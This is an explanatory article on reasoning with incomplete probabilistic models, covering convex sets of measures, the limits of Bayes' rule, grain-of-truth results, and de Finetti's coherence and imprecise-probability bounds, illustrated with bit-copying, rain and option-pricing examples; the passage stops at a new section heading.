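# Reasoning with incomplete models: how to price events that one's hypotheses leave open

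## What an incomplete hypothesis is, and why Bayes' rule needs complete ones

Reasoning with incomplete models, a topic in probability theory and epistemology, deals with theories that give probabilities to some events but not to others. Most theories that people hold are of this kind. A meteorologist's rainfall model contains nothing about next year's election, and a geneticist can estimate the probability that a child inherits a gene variant without having any view on who will have children with whom. Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical account of learning from evidence, cannot directly use such theories because it compares hypotheses by the probability they give to everything the reasoner observes. Researchers therefore ask what a partial theory implies about the events it leaves open, and which guarantees a forecast can still have when no available theory covers everything.

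### Events, measures and Bayes' rule

An event is something that either happens or does not, such as rain in Oslo tomorrow. Mathematicians represent it as the set of possible outcomes in which it happens. A probability measure gives each event under discussion a number between 0 and 1. It gives 1 to the event that contains every possible outcome, and when several events exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. A complete hypothesis is a single probability measure. For example, the hypothesis that a coin is fair and its tosses are independent is complete because it gives a probability to every event about the tosses, such as 1 in 1,024 for ten heads in a row. Completeness is unrelated to how confident we are in a hypothesis. We can be almost certain that a coin will never land on its edge, but that hypothesis is very incomplete because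 it leaves the probability of heads open.

The conditional probability of one event given another is the probability of both, divided by the probability of the given event. *Gruesome Predictions*, an essay on Bayesian prediction, illustrates the definition with two emeralds. Write GG for "both are green" and GB for "the first is green and the second blue". Given a green first emerald, the probability of a green second one is P(GG) / (P(GG) + P(GB)). A Bayesian assigns both of these probabilities before she sees any emeralds, so when she sees the first, her probability for the second is already fixed. This makes the method demanding, because her initial measure must already contain her response to every possible piece of evidence.

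Bayes' rule is the same definition, rearranged for the case in which one event is "hypothesis H is true" and the other is the data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the data come in. P(D | H) is the likelihood, the probability that H gives to the data. P(H | D) is the posterior, the probability of H after the data come in. The denominator P(D) is the average of the likelihoods of all the hypotheses on the list, weighted by their priors. This average is itself a probability measure, called the mixture, which a Bayesian uses to predict. When there are only two hypotheses, the denominator cancels, and the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods.

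### Incomplete models and open events

A partial theory is compatible with many probability measures, and it is natural to represent it by the set of all of them. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability measures. Convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member, as one would expect, because if two measures both give rain a probability of 0.3, so does any weighted average of them. A complete hypothesis is a set with one member.

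Kosoy's examples of incomplete models are modest rules. In one, each observation is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the only requirement is that the next observation is odd. In another, each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and the only requirement is that every value has a probability of at least 0.1 each time. This second rule fits any process observed through a sensor that reports a random value instead of the real one 30% of the time.

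An event is open relative to an incomplete model when the measures in the set give it different probabilities. Under the rule that the next number is odd, every measure gives "the next number is 1 or 3" probability 1. "The next number is 3" is open because some measures give it probability 0 and others 1.

A hypothesis can leave an event open for different reasons. Usually the hypothesis doesn't cover the event, as the rainfall model doesn't cover the election. Observation normally settles such an event. Once the election takes place, for example, we can see who won.

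In logic, a theory is a set of axioms, and a sentence is open when the axioms neither prove nor refute it. The standard axioms of set theory leave open the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. An outcome is a completion of the theory, which is a consistent way to decide every sentence, and the incomplete model consists of all probability measures over these completions. The continuum hypothesis is true in some completions and false in others. Waiting will not settle the question, as it would for an election, because no proof or refutation from those axioms exists.

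An event can also lie outside the measure. A measure assigns numbers only to the sets on a fixed list, called the measurable sets. Suppose someone has assigned 1/2 to "even" and 1/2 to "odd" for the roll of a die, and nothing finer. "Six" then has no probability. The measure can be extended to include "six" in many ways, which give it any value from 0 to 1/2. These extensions form a convex set, so the event becomes open in the sense above. With a die, one can fill the gap by assigning a probability to each face. In infinite spaces, some gaps may be permanent. Given the axiom of choice, no measure that agrees with ordinary length and gives a shifted set the same value as the original can cover every set of points on a line.

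### The number that Bayes' rule is missing

For example, a stream of bits arrives in pairs. The first bit of each pair is always 1, and the second copies the first with probability 0.9, independently each time. Theory A consists only of the copying rule. As an incomplete model, it contains every probability measure that obeys this rule, however the first bits behave. Every measure in the set gives probability 0.9 to the second bit equalling the first, but the set leaves open the probability that the first bit is 1.

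A typical record of 20 pairs contains 18 successful copies and 2 failures. Its likelihood is the product of the factors for the first bits and the factors for the second bits. Theory A gives the factors for the second bits, 0.9 for each success and 0.1 for each failure, which multiply to about 0.0015. It gives no factors for the first bits, so their product can be any number from 0 to 1, depending on which member of the set one picks. The likelihood of the whole record can therefore be anything from 0 to about 0.0015.

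Suppose A has a rival, theory B, a complete hypothesis on which the first bit is always 1 and the second is a fair coin. B gives the record a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. With equal priors, the posterior odds on A against B lie anywhere between zero and about 1,570 to 1, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine which theory is more probable. We also can't calculate the posterior of B, or of any other hypothesis on the list, because the denominator, P(D), includes A's missing likelihood.

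### How a true rule loses

The obvious fix is to fill the gap with a guess. Theory A doesn't assign a probability to the first bit, so we could treat that bit as a fair coin flip. The completed theory is a single measure, which Bayes' rule can be applied to.

Log-loss is a convenient way to score hypotheses. If a hypothesis gave probability p to what happened, its log-loss is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 1 bit per toss for a fair coin and zero for a correct prediction made with certainty. The difference between two hypotheses' total log-loss is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, so comparing the totals is Bayes' rule in another notation. For each pair, the completed theory A has a log-loss of 1 bit on the first bit and 0.47 on average on the second, or about 1.47 in total. Theory B has a log-loss of 0 on the first bit and 1 on the second. After 20 pairs the gap is typically a little over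 9 bits, which puts the odds at about 670 to 1 against A.

The completed theory, A, loses ground to B on every pair, whether or not the second bit copies the first. A gives the pair a probability of 0.45 when it does and 0.05 when it doesn't, while B gives it 0.5 either way. Even twenty perfect copies in a row would leave odds of 8 to 1 against A. A strong prior only delays the loss, and initial odds of a million to one in A's favor are gone after about 43 pairs.

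The mixture follows B and gives the second bit a probability of about 0.5, although A's rule is true and would have given it 0.9. A trader (a rule for placing bets) could bet only on second bits, at the mixture's even odds, and win nine times in ten.

The total log loss of a Bayesian mixture with equal priors on two hypotheses is never more than 1 bit above that of the better one, over any length of time, and that holds here. As an account of whole pairs, A with a fair first bit is worse than B. But on the second bits alone, the same record favours A over B by about 1,570 to 1, so it would be a mistake to read the result as evidence against the copying rule. The copying rule loses weight because of the fair-coin guess about the first bits, which is not part of theory A.

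### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian will answer that the list was badly chosen, and for this stream that answer is entirely adequate. The Bayesian can add theory C, which combines the two correct rules, that the first bit is always 1 and that the second copies it with probability 0.9. Theory C has an average log loss of 0.47 bits per pair. Even if its prior is a thousand times smaller than B's, its posterior probability typically catches up with B's after about 19 pairs, and the mixture then moves to the right prediction.

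Another reply is to keep theory A but complete it less crudely, by averaging over many possible behaviours of the first bits. A classic way to do this is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every bias of a coin as equally likely beforehand and predicts a 1 with probability (ones so far + 1) / (bits so far + 2). Under this rule, the log loss on twenty 1s in a row is 4.4 bits instead of 20, and A now beats B by about 75 to 1. But if the first bits had alternated between 1 and 0, the rule's predictions would have stayed near 1/2, and its log loss on those twenty bits would have been about 22 bits. A rival that predicted the alternation correctly but got the second bits wrong would then have beaten A by roughly 2,500 to 1.

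In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan (2022) asked Kosoy what one would lose by averaging over the convex set. She similarly answered that any average is still a single measure, and a single measure generally has guarantees only for worlds that match something in the prior.

One can add a hypothesis that combines alternation with copying, and do the same for each new pattern that somebody thinks of, but this fails when the first bits are too complex for any hypothesis in the class. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) gives an ordinary example, in which a program sees an image of a handwritten character, then its label, then another image, and so on. A fairly simple rule leads from image to label, but no simple rule, and perhaps no computable one, generates the images. Kosoy told Filan that in such a case Bayesian updating fails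 to converge even on the part of the data for which the class contains the correct rule.

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) listed the copied-bits puzzle, with exact copying and arbitrary first bits, as unsolved. Lattimore and colleagues then proved that the usual form of Solomonoff induction, a mixture over all computable hypotheses, fails to learn the copying rule on some sequences, though a normalised version always learns it. So even a very broad class of hypotheses does not by itself ensure that a true partial rule is learned, and whether it is learned can depend on what looks like a technicality.

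Another partial defence needs no larger class. If every theory on the list splits into a rule for first bits and a rule for second bits, a Bayesian can give the two kinds of rule independent priors. The likelihoods then factor, the first bits cancel out of the comparison between second-bit rules, and copying wins because it predicts the second bits best. This works because all the theories leave the same gap, which is not true of partial theories in general. For example, a theory that the next number is odd and a theory that it is at least 2 divide the possible observations differently, so no single split suits both.

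### Realizability and the grain of truth

Learning theorists call a problem realizable when the true process is one of the learner's hypotheses. Game theorists have a closely related condition, the grain of truth. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1990) considered two players in an infinitely repeated game, each with private beliefs about the other's strategy. The beliefs contain a grain of truth if each player gives positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent actually uses. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players eventually predict the play accurately and settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best reply to the other. Realizability and the grain of truth are equivalent if the list of hypotheses is countable and every entry has a positive prior.

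This result rests on a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins published in 1962. As Miller and Sanchirico (1996) explain it, two observers' forecasts of a sequence converge if their priors agree on which events are possible. For a single learner the condition, called absolute continuity, is that every event with positive probability under the true process also has positive probability under the learner's mixture. This condition fails easily, as it does for the stream of pairs. The true process gives probability 1 to the event "the first bit is always 1, and in the long run nine second bits in ten copy it". The completed theory A gives this event probability 0 because a fair coin does not land on the same side for ever, and B gives it 0 because its second bits match the first only half the time. Every mixture of the two therefore gives it 0 as well. Miller and Sanchirico wrote their own proof of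 convergence to clarify the role of absolute continuity, and they thought the condition cast doubt on the relevance of the result.

A learner without a grain of truth does not always forecast badly. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* applies Laplace's rule to three sequences of coin flips. If the coin has a fixed bias, the forecasts converge to it, though even here there is strictly no grain of truth, because the uniform prior gives each individual bias probability zero. If heads and tails alternate, the forecasts settle at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best that any fixed bias can do. If the flips come in blocks of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on), the forecasts never settle. At the end of each long block, they give a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just been coming up, and the next block consists entirely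 of the other side. The learner cannot tell from its prior which of these situations it is in.

A reasoner that is part of the world it describes faces two obstacles to making its class of hypotheses large enough to include the true process. The more mundane one is size. Kosoy points out that a forecaster which works with a list of hypotheses always needs more computation than any hypothesis on the list. The true process can therefore be on the list only if the world is simpler than the forecaster, and a world that contains the forecaster and much else is not simpler. In an earlier interview with Filan, Kosoy called Bayesians dogmatic on this point because all their hypotheses have low computational complexity, so they give probability 1 to the world having low complexity too, and no evidence can change that. *The World Is Bigger!*, a paper on machine learning, likewise treats an agent as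 constrained by being inside its environment, whatever its capacity.

One commenter on the introduction to the subject objected that one can learn a rule without running it. Suppose a learner must work out which of two functions is being used to label networks. One gives the size of a network's largest fully connected group, and the other gives the size of its largest group without any connections. Both are infeasible to compute in general, but a learner who can choose the examples can identify the function from the label of one fully connected network. The reply was that this example is valid but contrived, and that a class broad enough to include an exact description of the universe would be impossible either to write down or to learn from. That seems right for exact descriptions of the universe, which realizability requires, but the example shows that complexity alone does not determine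 what one can learn.

The other obstacle is self-reference, which extra computing power does not obviously remove. A person who hears a prediction of her own behaviour can do the opposite. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that the problem becomes circular with several reasoners, because each one's list of hypotheses must contain the others' strategies, which depend on the others' lists. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows that the known small solutions are fragile, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A Bayesian who believes that the opponent's strategy is "cooperate until step t or until the other defects, then defect for ever", for some t, will play a strategy of the same form, so the grain of truth holds. If the class of strategies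 also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class. *Impossibility of predicting* proves that in some very simple games where the players do not know each other's payoffs, rational players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever their priors.

These results do not rule out every solution. Leike and colleagues constructed a class that contains all computable strategies together with the best responses to beliefs about them, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrected and completed the argument for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting. The construction gives every player access to a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult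 the oracle. If a program asks which of its own outputs is more likely and then produces the other one, the oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random. A computer can approximate such an oracle ever more closely, but nobody can tell at any given moment how close the approximation is. The grain of truth is therefore a consistent idea for reasoners who model each other, but this construction relies on an oracle that actual reasoners can only approximate.

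An incomplete model only requires the true process to lie somewhere in its convex set, and the set for theory A includes processes whose first bits no program can compute. Kosoy calls this setting "partially realizable". The requirement can still fail. If second bits copied first bits only eight times in ten, the true process would lie outside theory A's set, no matter how much else A leaves open.

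## The range of prices that a partial theory allows

A partial theory usually limits the probabilities of the events it leaves open. Suppose a forecaster gives rain on Saturday (event A) a probability of 0.6 and rain on Sunday (event B) a probability of 0.7, but has no view on how the two are related. This leaves open the probability of "A and B", rain on both days, but it must still be between 0.3 and 0.6. It cannot be higher than 0.6, because rain on both days includes rain on Saturday. If it were lower than 0.3, the probability of rain on at least one day, which is 0.6 + 0.7 minus the probability of "A and B", would be greater than 1. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti found the general rule by treating probabilities as prices for bets.

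### Coherence and Dutch books

A share in an event pays 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. In 1931 de Finetti imagined a bookmaker who posts a price for shares in each of several events. The bookmaker must then trade any number of shares at that price, and the customer chooses whether to buy or sell. Maggis (2023) translates de Finetti's reasoning in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*. The terms of a single bet might reflect someone's love or fear of risk more than his beliefs, but a bookmaker who has to take either side of every bet must respect the laws of probability whatever his tastes.

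Prices are coherent if no finite set of bets against them is certain to win at least some fixed positive amount. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. For example, if the bookmaker prices rain on Saturday at 0.6 and no rain at 0.5, a customer can sell him one share in each for 1.1 in total. Exactly one of the shares pays out, so the customer pays the bookmaker 1 and keeps 0.1 whether or not it rains.

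De Finetti considered a bookmaker who prices every event in an algebra, a collection that also contains every event one can build from its members with "not", "and" and "or". He proved that the prices are coherent exactly when they form a finitely additive probability measure. In particular, if A and B exclude each other, the price of "A or B" must be the sum of their prices (the sum rule).

Suppose A and B exclude each other and a share in "A or B" costs more than a share in A and a share in B together. A customer can sell the share in "A or B", buy the other two and keep the difference, because the two shares together pay the same as the one he sold in every case. If the share in "A or B" costs less, he does the reverse. Conversely, if the prices form a probability measure, the expected gain from any set of bets under that measure is zero. A gain of at least some fixed positive amount in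 every case would have a positive expectation, so no Dutch book exists.

The word "finitely" matters only when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Most textbooks also require the sum rule to hold for infinite sequences of events, a property called countable additivity. Coherence does not require it, because a Dutch book contains only finitely many bets.

### De Finetti's fundamental theorem

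A forecaster with a partial theory has prices for only some events. By de Finetti's fundamental theorem of probability, if those prices are coherent, any further event has a lowest and a highest price that keep the whole list coherent, and every price between them does too. Sometimes the lowest and highest prices are the same. For instance, a price of 0.6 for rain on Saturday forces a price of 0.4 for a dry Saturday.

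The coherent prices form an interval because the incomplete model is convex. If one of its measures gives the new event a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.6, their weighted averages give it every value in between.

When there are finitely many cases, one can find both ends by linear programming, a standard method for making a weighted sum as large or as small as possible under linear constraints. The rain example has four cases. Write q₁ for the probability of rain on both days, q₂ for Saturday only, q₃ for Sunday only and q₄ for neither. The task is to minimise q₁, and then to maximise it, subject to

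q₁ + q₂ = 0.6

q₁ + q₃ = 0.7

q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ = 1

with no q below zero. The constraints imply that q₄ = q₁ − 0.3, so q₁ is at least 0.3. They also imply that q₂ = 0.6 − q₁, so q₁ is at most 0.6. In general, if the theory gives the events E₁, …, Eₘ the prices p₁, …, pₘ, the lower and upper prices of an event E are

the minimum and maximum of Σ qᵢ over the cases i in E,

subject to Σ qᵢ = pⱼ over the cases i in Eⱼ, for each j,

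where all the qᵢ together sum to 1 and none is negative.

*Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms* (2020) explains that the same theorem holds for conditional probabilities. The probability of rain on Sunday given rain on Saturday is q₁/0.6, so it can be anything from 0.5 to 1. *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (2013) points out that if the condition has probability zero, the stated prices may not restrict the conditional probability at all.

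Pricing rain on both days at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 is coherent, but it assumes that the two days are independent, which is not part of the forecaster's theory. *Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions* (2017) gives a medical example in which such an assumption makes a large difference. Three radiologists read the same X-ray for asbestosis, and the majority decides. The available data were that 12% of patients receive a positive verdict and that 42% of the positive verdicts are split. An earlier analysis by Tweedie and Mengersen assumed that the three diagnoses are independent given the patient's true condition. Under that assumption, if each radiologist also detects 82% of true cases, a patient diagnosed as ill by a given radiologist is actually ill with probability 0.734.

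The 2017 paper replaces independence with weaker judgements, such as that it makes no difference which of the three radiologists dissents. Some of these judgements are quadratic constraints, so the calculation needs more than a linear program, but the principle is the same. The probability that Tweedie and Mengersen put at 0.734 can then be anything from 0 to 0.932, but the chance that the majority detects a true case stays between 0.820 and 0.915. So the data and the weaker judgements determine the majority's chance fairly well, while the figure for a single radiologist came almost entirely from the independence assumption.

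### The cheapest portfolio that covers a bet

One can also find the ends of the range by using combinations of bets instead of probability measures. The upper price of an event is the cost of the cheapest portfolio of priced shares and cash that pays at least as much as a share in the event in every case. The lower price is the cost of the most expensive such portfolio that never pays more than the share. In the rain example, two small portfolios prove the bounds.

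| Weather | Share in "A and B" | One share in A (cost 0.6) | One share in A and one in B, less 1 in cash (cost 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on both days | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Saturday only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sunday only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose the forecaster prices "A and B" at 0.65. A customer can sell him a share in it, buy a share in A for 0.6 and gain at least 0.05 whatever happens. If the price is instead 0.25, the customer buys a share in "A and B" and sells one share each in A and B for a total of 1.3, which leaves him with 1.05. If it rains on both days, he pays out 2 and receives 1. If it rains on only one day, he pays out 1. He gains 0.05 in either case, and 1.05 if both days are dry.

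The search for the cheapest covering portfolio is itself a linear program. One chooses an amount of cash c and a number of shares xⱼ in each priced event, either of which may be negative, in order to

minimise c + Σ xⱼpⱼ,

subject to c + Σ xⱼ ≥ 1 in every case where E occurs and ≥ 0 in every other case,

where the sum in each constraint runs over the priced events that occur in that case. Mathematicians call this the dual of the program for the maximum, and people in finance call it superhedging.

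No covering portfolio can cost less than the upper price. Every measure in the incomplete model agrees with the stated prices, so a portfolio's expected payoff under each measure equals its cost. If the portfolio always pays at least as much as a share in E, it must cost at least the probability that each measure gives to E. It is harder to show that some covering portfolio costs exactly the largest of these probabilities, which follows from the duality theorem of linear programming. Maggis proves a version of this result for all bounded payoffs, allowing infinitely many cases, and notes that de Finetti did not state the equality.

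### An option on a stock

Traders face the same problem when they want to price a contract that has no market of its own. Suppose a stock costs 100 today and will be worth 120, 100 or 80 tomorrow, and cash earns no interest. A call option with a strike of 100 is the right to buy the stock tomorrow for 100. It will be worth 20 if the stock rises and nothing otherwise.

The incomplete model contains every measure under which the expected value of the stock tomorrow is 100. Each of these measures gives the rise and the fall the same probability q, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The expected payoff of the option is 20q, so the coherent prices run from 0 to 10. The covering portfolio for the upper end is half a share less 40 in cash, which costs 50 − 40 = 10. It pays 20 if the stock rises, 10 if it stays the same and 0 if it falls, while the option pays 20, 0 and 0.

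At a price of exactly 10, nobody can make a Dutch book, but a trader could sell the option and buy the portfolio at no net cost. He would break even if the stock rose or fell and gain 10 if it stayed at 100. At a price of 0, he could take the option for nothing and might profit, with no risk of loss. Economists call any trade that costs nothing, cannot lose and might win an "arbitrage". To exclude arbitrage, the pricing measure must give every possible outcome a positive probability. Here q must then lie strictly between 0 and 1/2, so the arbitrage-free prices lie strictly between 0 and 10.

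With infinitely many outcomes, coherence can be weaker still. Maggis considers a claim that pays a number between 0 and 1, but never 0, and prices it at 0. Anyone who gets the claim for free is certain to gain, but the gain can be arbitrarily small. No fixed positive amount is guaranteed, so the price is coherent. No countably additive measure gives the claim an expected value of zero, although a finitely additive one does.

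The width of the option's range depends on which outcomes are possible and which other claims have prices. If the stock could only rise to 120 or fall to 80, half a share less 40 in cash would pay the same as the option, so the option would have to cost 10. If all three outcomes are possible and a claim that pays 1 if the stock stays at 100 trades at 0.4, then q must be 0.3 and the option must cost 6. A trader's opinion about whether the stock will rise has no effect on either price.

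The fundamental theorem of asset pricing, which links the absence of arbitrage to the existence of a pricing measure, dates from the 1970s. Maggis quotes the decision theorist Robert Nau, who observed that de Finetti had discovered the same result 40 years earlier. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) treats the two as one theorem, in which the same list of numbers can serve as beliefs or as prices. A Dutch book still differs from an arbitrage, but the difference affects only the ends of the price range.

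### Inner and outer measure

Measure theory has an older way to bound the probability of an event to which a measure assigns no value. The outer measure of a set is the smallest measure of any measurable set that contains it (or the limit these measures approach, if there is no smallest). The inner measure is the largest measure of any measurable set inside it. In the die example, where only "even" and "odd" have probabilities, the smallest measurable set that contains "six" is "even", so the outer measure of "six" is 1/2. The only measurable set inside "six" is the empty set, so its inner measure is 0.

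Łoś and Marczewski (1949), in *Extensions of measure*, proved that one can extend a measure to a new set with any value between the set's lower and upper bounds. One extension gives the new set as much probability as possible, so "six" gets all of the 1/2 assigned to "even". Another gives it as little as possible, so "six" gets 0 and "two or four" gets the 1/2. Weighted averages of these two extensions give "six" every value in between.

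When the priced events form an algebra, this range is the same as the range from covering portfolios. For any portfolio that covers a share in the target event, the cases in which the portfolio pays at least 1 form an event in the algebra, so that event has a price. It contains the target event, and a single share in it never pays more than the portfolio. The search therefore only needs to consider single shares.

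When several new events are priced together, the price of one can limit the prices of the others. "Two", "four" and "six" each have an outer measure of 1/2, but their prices can total only 1/2. Adding many sets at once is harder under countable additivity. *Extending Finite Measures to Perturbed σ-Algebras* (Peskir, 1998) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a countably additive extension to exist when one adds finitely many sets, or an infinite sequence of sets that do not overlap. *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (2012) explains that under de Finetti's weaker requirement, a coherent extension to any larger class of events always exists, so the range of coherent prices is never empty.

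### Which events have exact prices

The events with exact prices under a partial theory often do not form an algebra. The rain forecaster, for example, has exact prices for A and for B but not for "A and B". Derr and Williamson (2023), in *The Set Structure of Precision*, asked what structure the collection of exactly priced events must have. If an event has an exact price, so does its negation, and if two mutually exclusive events have exact prices, so does "one or the other". A collection with these two properties that also contains the impossible event is called a pre-Dynkin system, and it need not contain the intersection of two of its members. A database that releases statistics on single attributes but not on their combinations has this structure.

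Two events can also have exact long-run frequencies when their intersection has none. For example, half of all whole numbers are even. We can build a second set by splitting the whole numbers into blocks, each twice as long as the last, and taking only the even numbers from one block, only the odd numbers from the next, and so on. This set also contains half of all whole numbers in the long run, but the proportion of numbers that are both even and in the set keeps moving between about 1/6 and 1/3.

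When the exactly priced events do not form an algebra, inner and outer measure can give too wide a range. Derr and Williamson use an example with four possible outcomes, in which "1 or 2" has probability 0.5 and "1 or 3" has probability 0.2. It follows that "3 or 4" has probability 0.5 and "2 or 4" has 0.8, but the probability of "1 or 4" is left open. The only exactly priced event that contains "1 or 4" is the certain one, and the only one inside it is the impossible one, so its inner and outer measures are 0 and 1. Its coherent prices, however, run from 0.3 to 0.7. The upper limit is 0.7 because a share in "1 or 3" and a share in "3 or 4" together cost 0.7 and pay at least 1 whenever "1 or 4" occurs. Outer measure gives a higher limit because it considers only single events, not combinations of shares.

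Prices on such a collection can also obey the sum rule and still be incoherent. Suppose three people will each vote yes or no, and a bookmaker prices each of these events at 0.9: the first two disagree, the last two disagree, and the first and last disagree. None of the three events excludes another, so the sum rule does not apply to them, and any two of the prices are coherent together. But at most two of the three pairs can disagree, so a customer who sells the bookmaker one share in each event receives 2.7 and pays back at most 2. Derr and Williamson prove that exact prices on a pre-Dynkin system are coherent if and only if some measure on a full algebra agrees with all of them, and here no such measure exists.

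### Separate prices for buying and selling

So far, the forecaster has had to be willing to both buy and sell at every price he states, which assumes a rather definite opinion. The statistician Peter Walley dropped this requirement in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* places the book in a tradition that starts with de Finetti and includes C. A. B. Smith and Peter Williams. In Walley's theory, the lower price of a share is the most the forecaster will pay for it, and the upper price is the least he will sell it for. He can leave a gap between the two, and he doesn't have to name prices for every event.

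Separate prices can be safe from a Dutch book even when one is lower than the others imply. Suppose a man will pay up to 0.3 for a share in "Smith wins the election", up to 0.4 for "Jones wins" and up to 0.5 for "Smith or Jones wins". Nobody can use these offers to make him lose for certain. But he is already willing to pay 0.7 for the first two shares, which together pay exactly what the third pays, so he should be willing to pay up to 0.7 for the third as well. Walley calls lower prices coherent only if no combination of the other offers implies a higher price for any share.

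Natural extension is Walley's method for deriving these implications. It gives every event the highest buying price that the stated offers imply, which is the smallest probability that any measure within the stated bounds assigns to the event. For "Smith or Jones wins", this is 0.7. For an event without a stated price, it gives bounds on the price, as de Finetti's theorem does. If the weather forecaster would buy A at 0.5 and sell it at 0.65, and would buy B at 0.6 and sell it at 0.75, natural extension gives "A and B" a buying price of 0.1 and a selling price of 0.65.

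The lower envelope theorem ensures that this always works. As *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015) states it, lower prices are coherent exactly when they are the smallest values given by some set of coherent exact prices. Bickis notes in *The Geometry of Imprecise Inference* that working with lower and upper prices is therefore equivalent to working with a set of probability measures. This equivalence holds only if the prices cover gambles with payoffs of any size, not just shares in events.

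A list of ranges for individual events can lose information that the set of probability measures contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and so can the probability of yellow. But the two add up to 2/3 in every measure in the set, which the two ranges alone do not imply.

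One can take such a range as bounds on an exact probability that the theory leaves unknown, or deny that the open event has an exact probability. Derr and Williamson report Walley's remark that de Finetti considered only the first view. The range is calculated the same way on both views, but they disagree about whether someone who gives only a range still has an exact probability to find.

### Upper probability in a betting game

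Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk define probability by the cost of a bet. In their theory, a player starts with some capital and bets in successive rounds at the prices offered. He may not go into debt, but he can adapt each bet to what has happened so far. The upper probability of an event is the smallest starting capital with which he can guarantee having at least 1 if the event occurs. The lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of the event not occurring.

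This definition suits theories that set prices for some rounds and not for others. Take theory A, under which the second bit of each pair copies the first with probability 0.9. The player can bet on each copy once he has seen the first bit, but he cannot bet on the first bits, which the theory leaves open. Suppose he starts with 0.001 and stakes all of it on a failure to copy, at a price of 0.1 per share. If the copy fails, he has 0.01. If he stakes everything the same way on the next two pairs and both copies fail, he has 1. The upper probability of three failures in a row is therefore 0.001. The event that the first three pairs all begin with 1 has an upper probability of 1 and a lower probability of 0, because the player has no way to bet on it.

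One can prove familiar laws in this setting without a measure over the whole sequence. If the player can bet on every copy at 0.9, he has a strategy that never puts him in debt and makes him infinitely rich on any sequence in which the proportion of copies does not settle at 0.9. The upper probability of such a sequence is therefore zero, whatever rule, if any, produces the first bits. So the theory predicts the long-run proportion of copies even though it gives no probabilities for half of the data.

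### Why the range can be hard to compute

The linear programs above have one unknown for each possible case, and the number of cases grows quickly with the number of statements. Two statements that can each be true or false give four cases, and 30 give more than a billion.

Clever methods often avoid listing all the cases, but no known method is fast for every problem. Take a complicated sentence in propositional logic (simple statements joined by "not", "and" and "or") and suppose that nothing else has a price. The upper price of the sentence is 1 if some combination of truth values makes it true, and 0 if none does. A method that always computed upper prices quickly would therefore also tell us quickly whether such a combination exists. This is the satisfiability problem, and a fast general method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check.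 Computer scientists call a problem at least this difficult NP-hard, and most doubt that a fast general method exists.

Checking whether a list of prices is coherent is also NP-hard, because a price of 1 for a single sentence is coherent only if the sentence can be true. But coherence, when it holds, has a short proof. If m prices are coherent, some measure that uses at most m + 1 of the cases reproduces them all, and anyone given that measure can verify it quickly.

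A forecaster with opinions on many related statements may therefore have incoherent prices without anyone being able to find the Dutch book. He can still use looser bounds. If he can prove that a portfolio always pays at least as much as a share in an event, the portfolio's price is a valid upper limit on the event's price. For example, he can tell without listing cases that "A and B" should not be priced above A. But he may be unable to find out how much lower the tightest limit is.

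### What coherence leaves undetermined

Coherence gives no reason to prefer one price within the range to another. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) points out that de Finetti did not specify how to choose. Two forecasters who agree about each day separately may price rain on both days differently, one at 0.3 and the other at 0.6. Neither is open to a Dutch book. But a customer can buy a share from the first, sell it to the second and keep 0.3, so the coherence of each member does not protect a group whose members choose different prices.

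A forecaster who wants exact prices can set them one event at a time, recalculating the ranges after each choice. By the theorem, there is always a coherent price for the next event. He cannot choose all the prices at once from the original ranges. Those ranges allow 0.6 for rain on both days and 0.3 for rain on Saturday only, but the two prices must add up to 0.6. If he chooses 0.6 for rain on both days, he has to price rain on Saturday only at 0. The order in which he considers the events can therefore affect his final prices, unless he uses a rule that sets them together, such as the principle of maximum entropy, which gives 0.42 for rain on both days.

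Coherence also does not require prices to agree with the facts. Suppose a forecaster offers these prices every weekend and always prices a share in rain on both days at 0.6, in a place where this happens on three weekends in ten. A customer who sells him a share each time will gain 0.3 per weekend on average. The customer is not certain to win any of those bets, so the forecaster's prices remain coherent however much he loses.

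## Choosing one completion: indifference, priors over complete theories, universal mixtures

A forecaster who has to name a single price for an open event can choose one measure from the incomplete model and take all her prices from it. Every such completion is coherent, so she needs a reason other than coherence to prefer one. Under most proposals, she chooses the measure that adds as little as possible to what the theory already contains.

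### Indifference and maximum entropy

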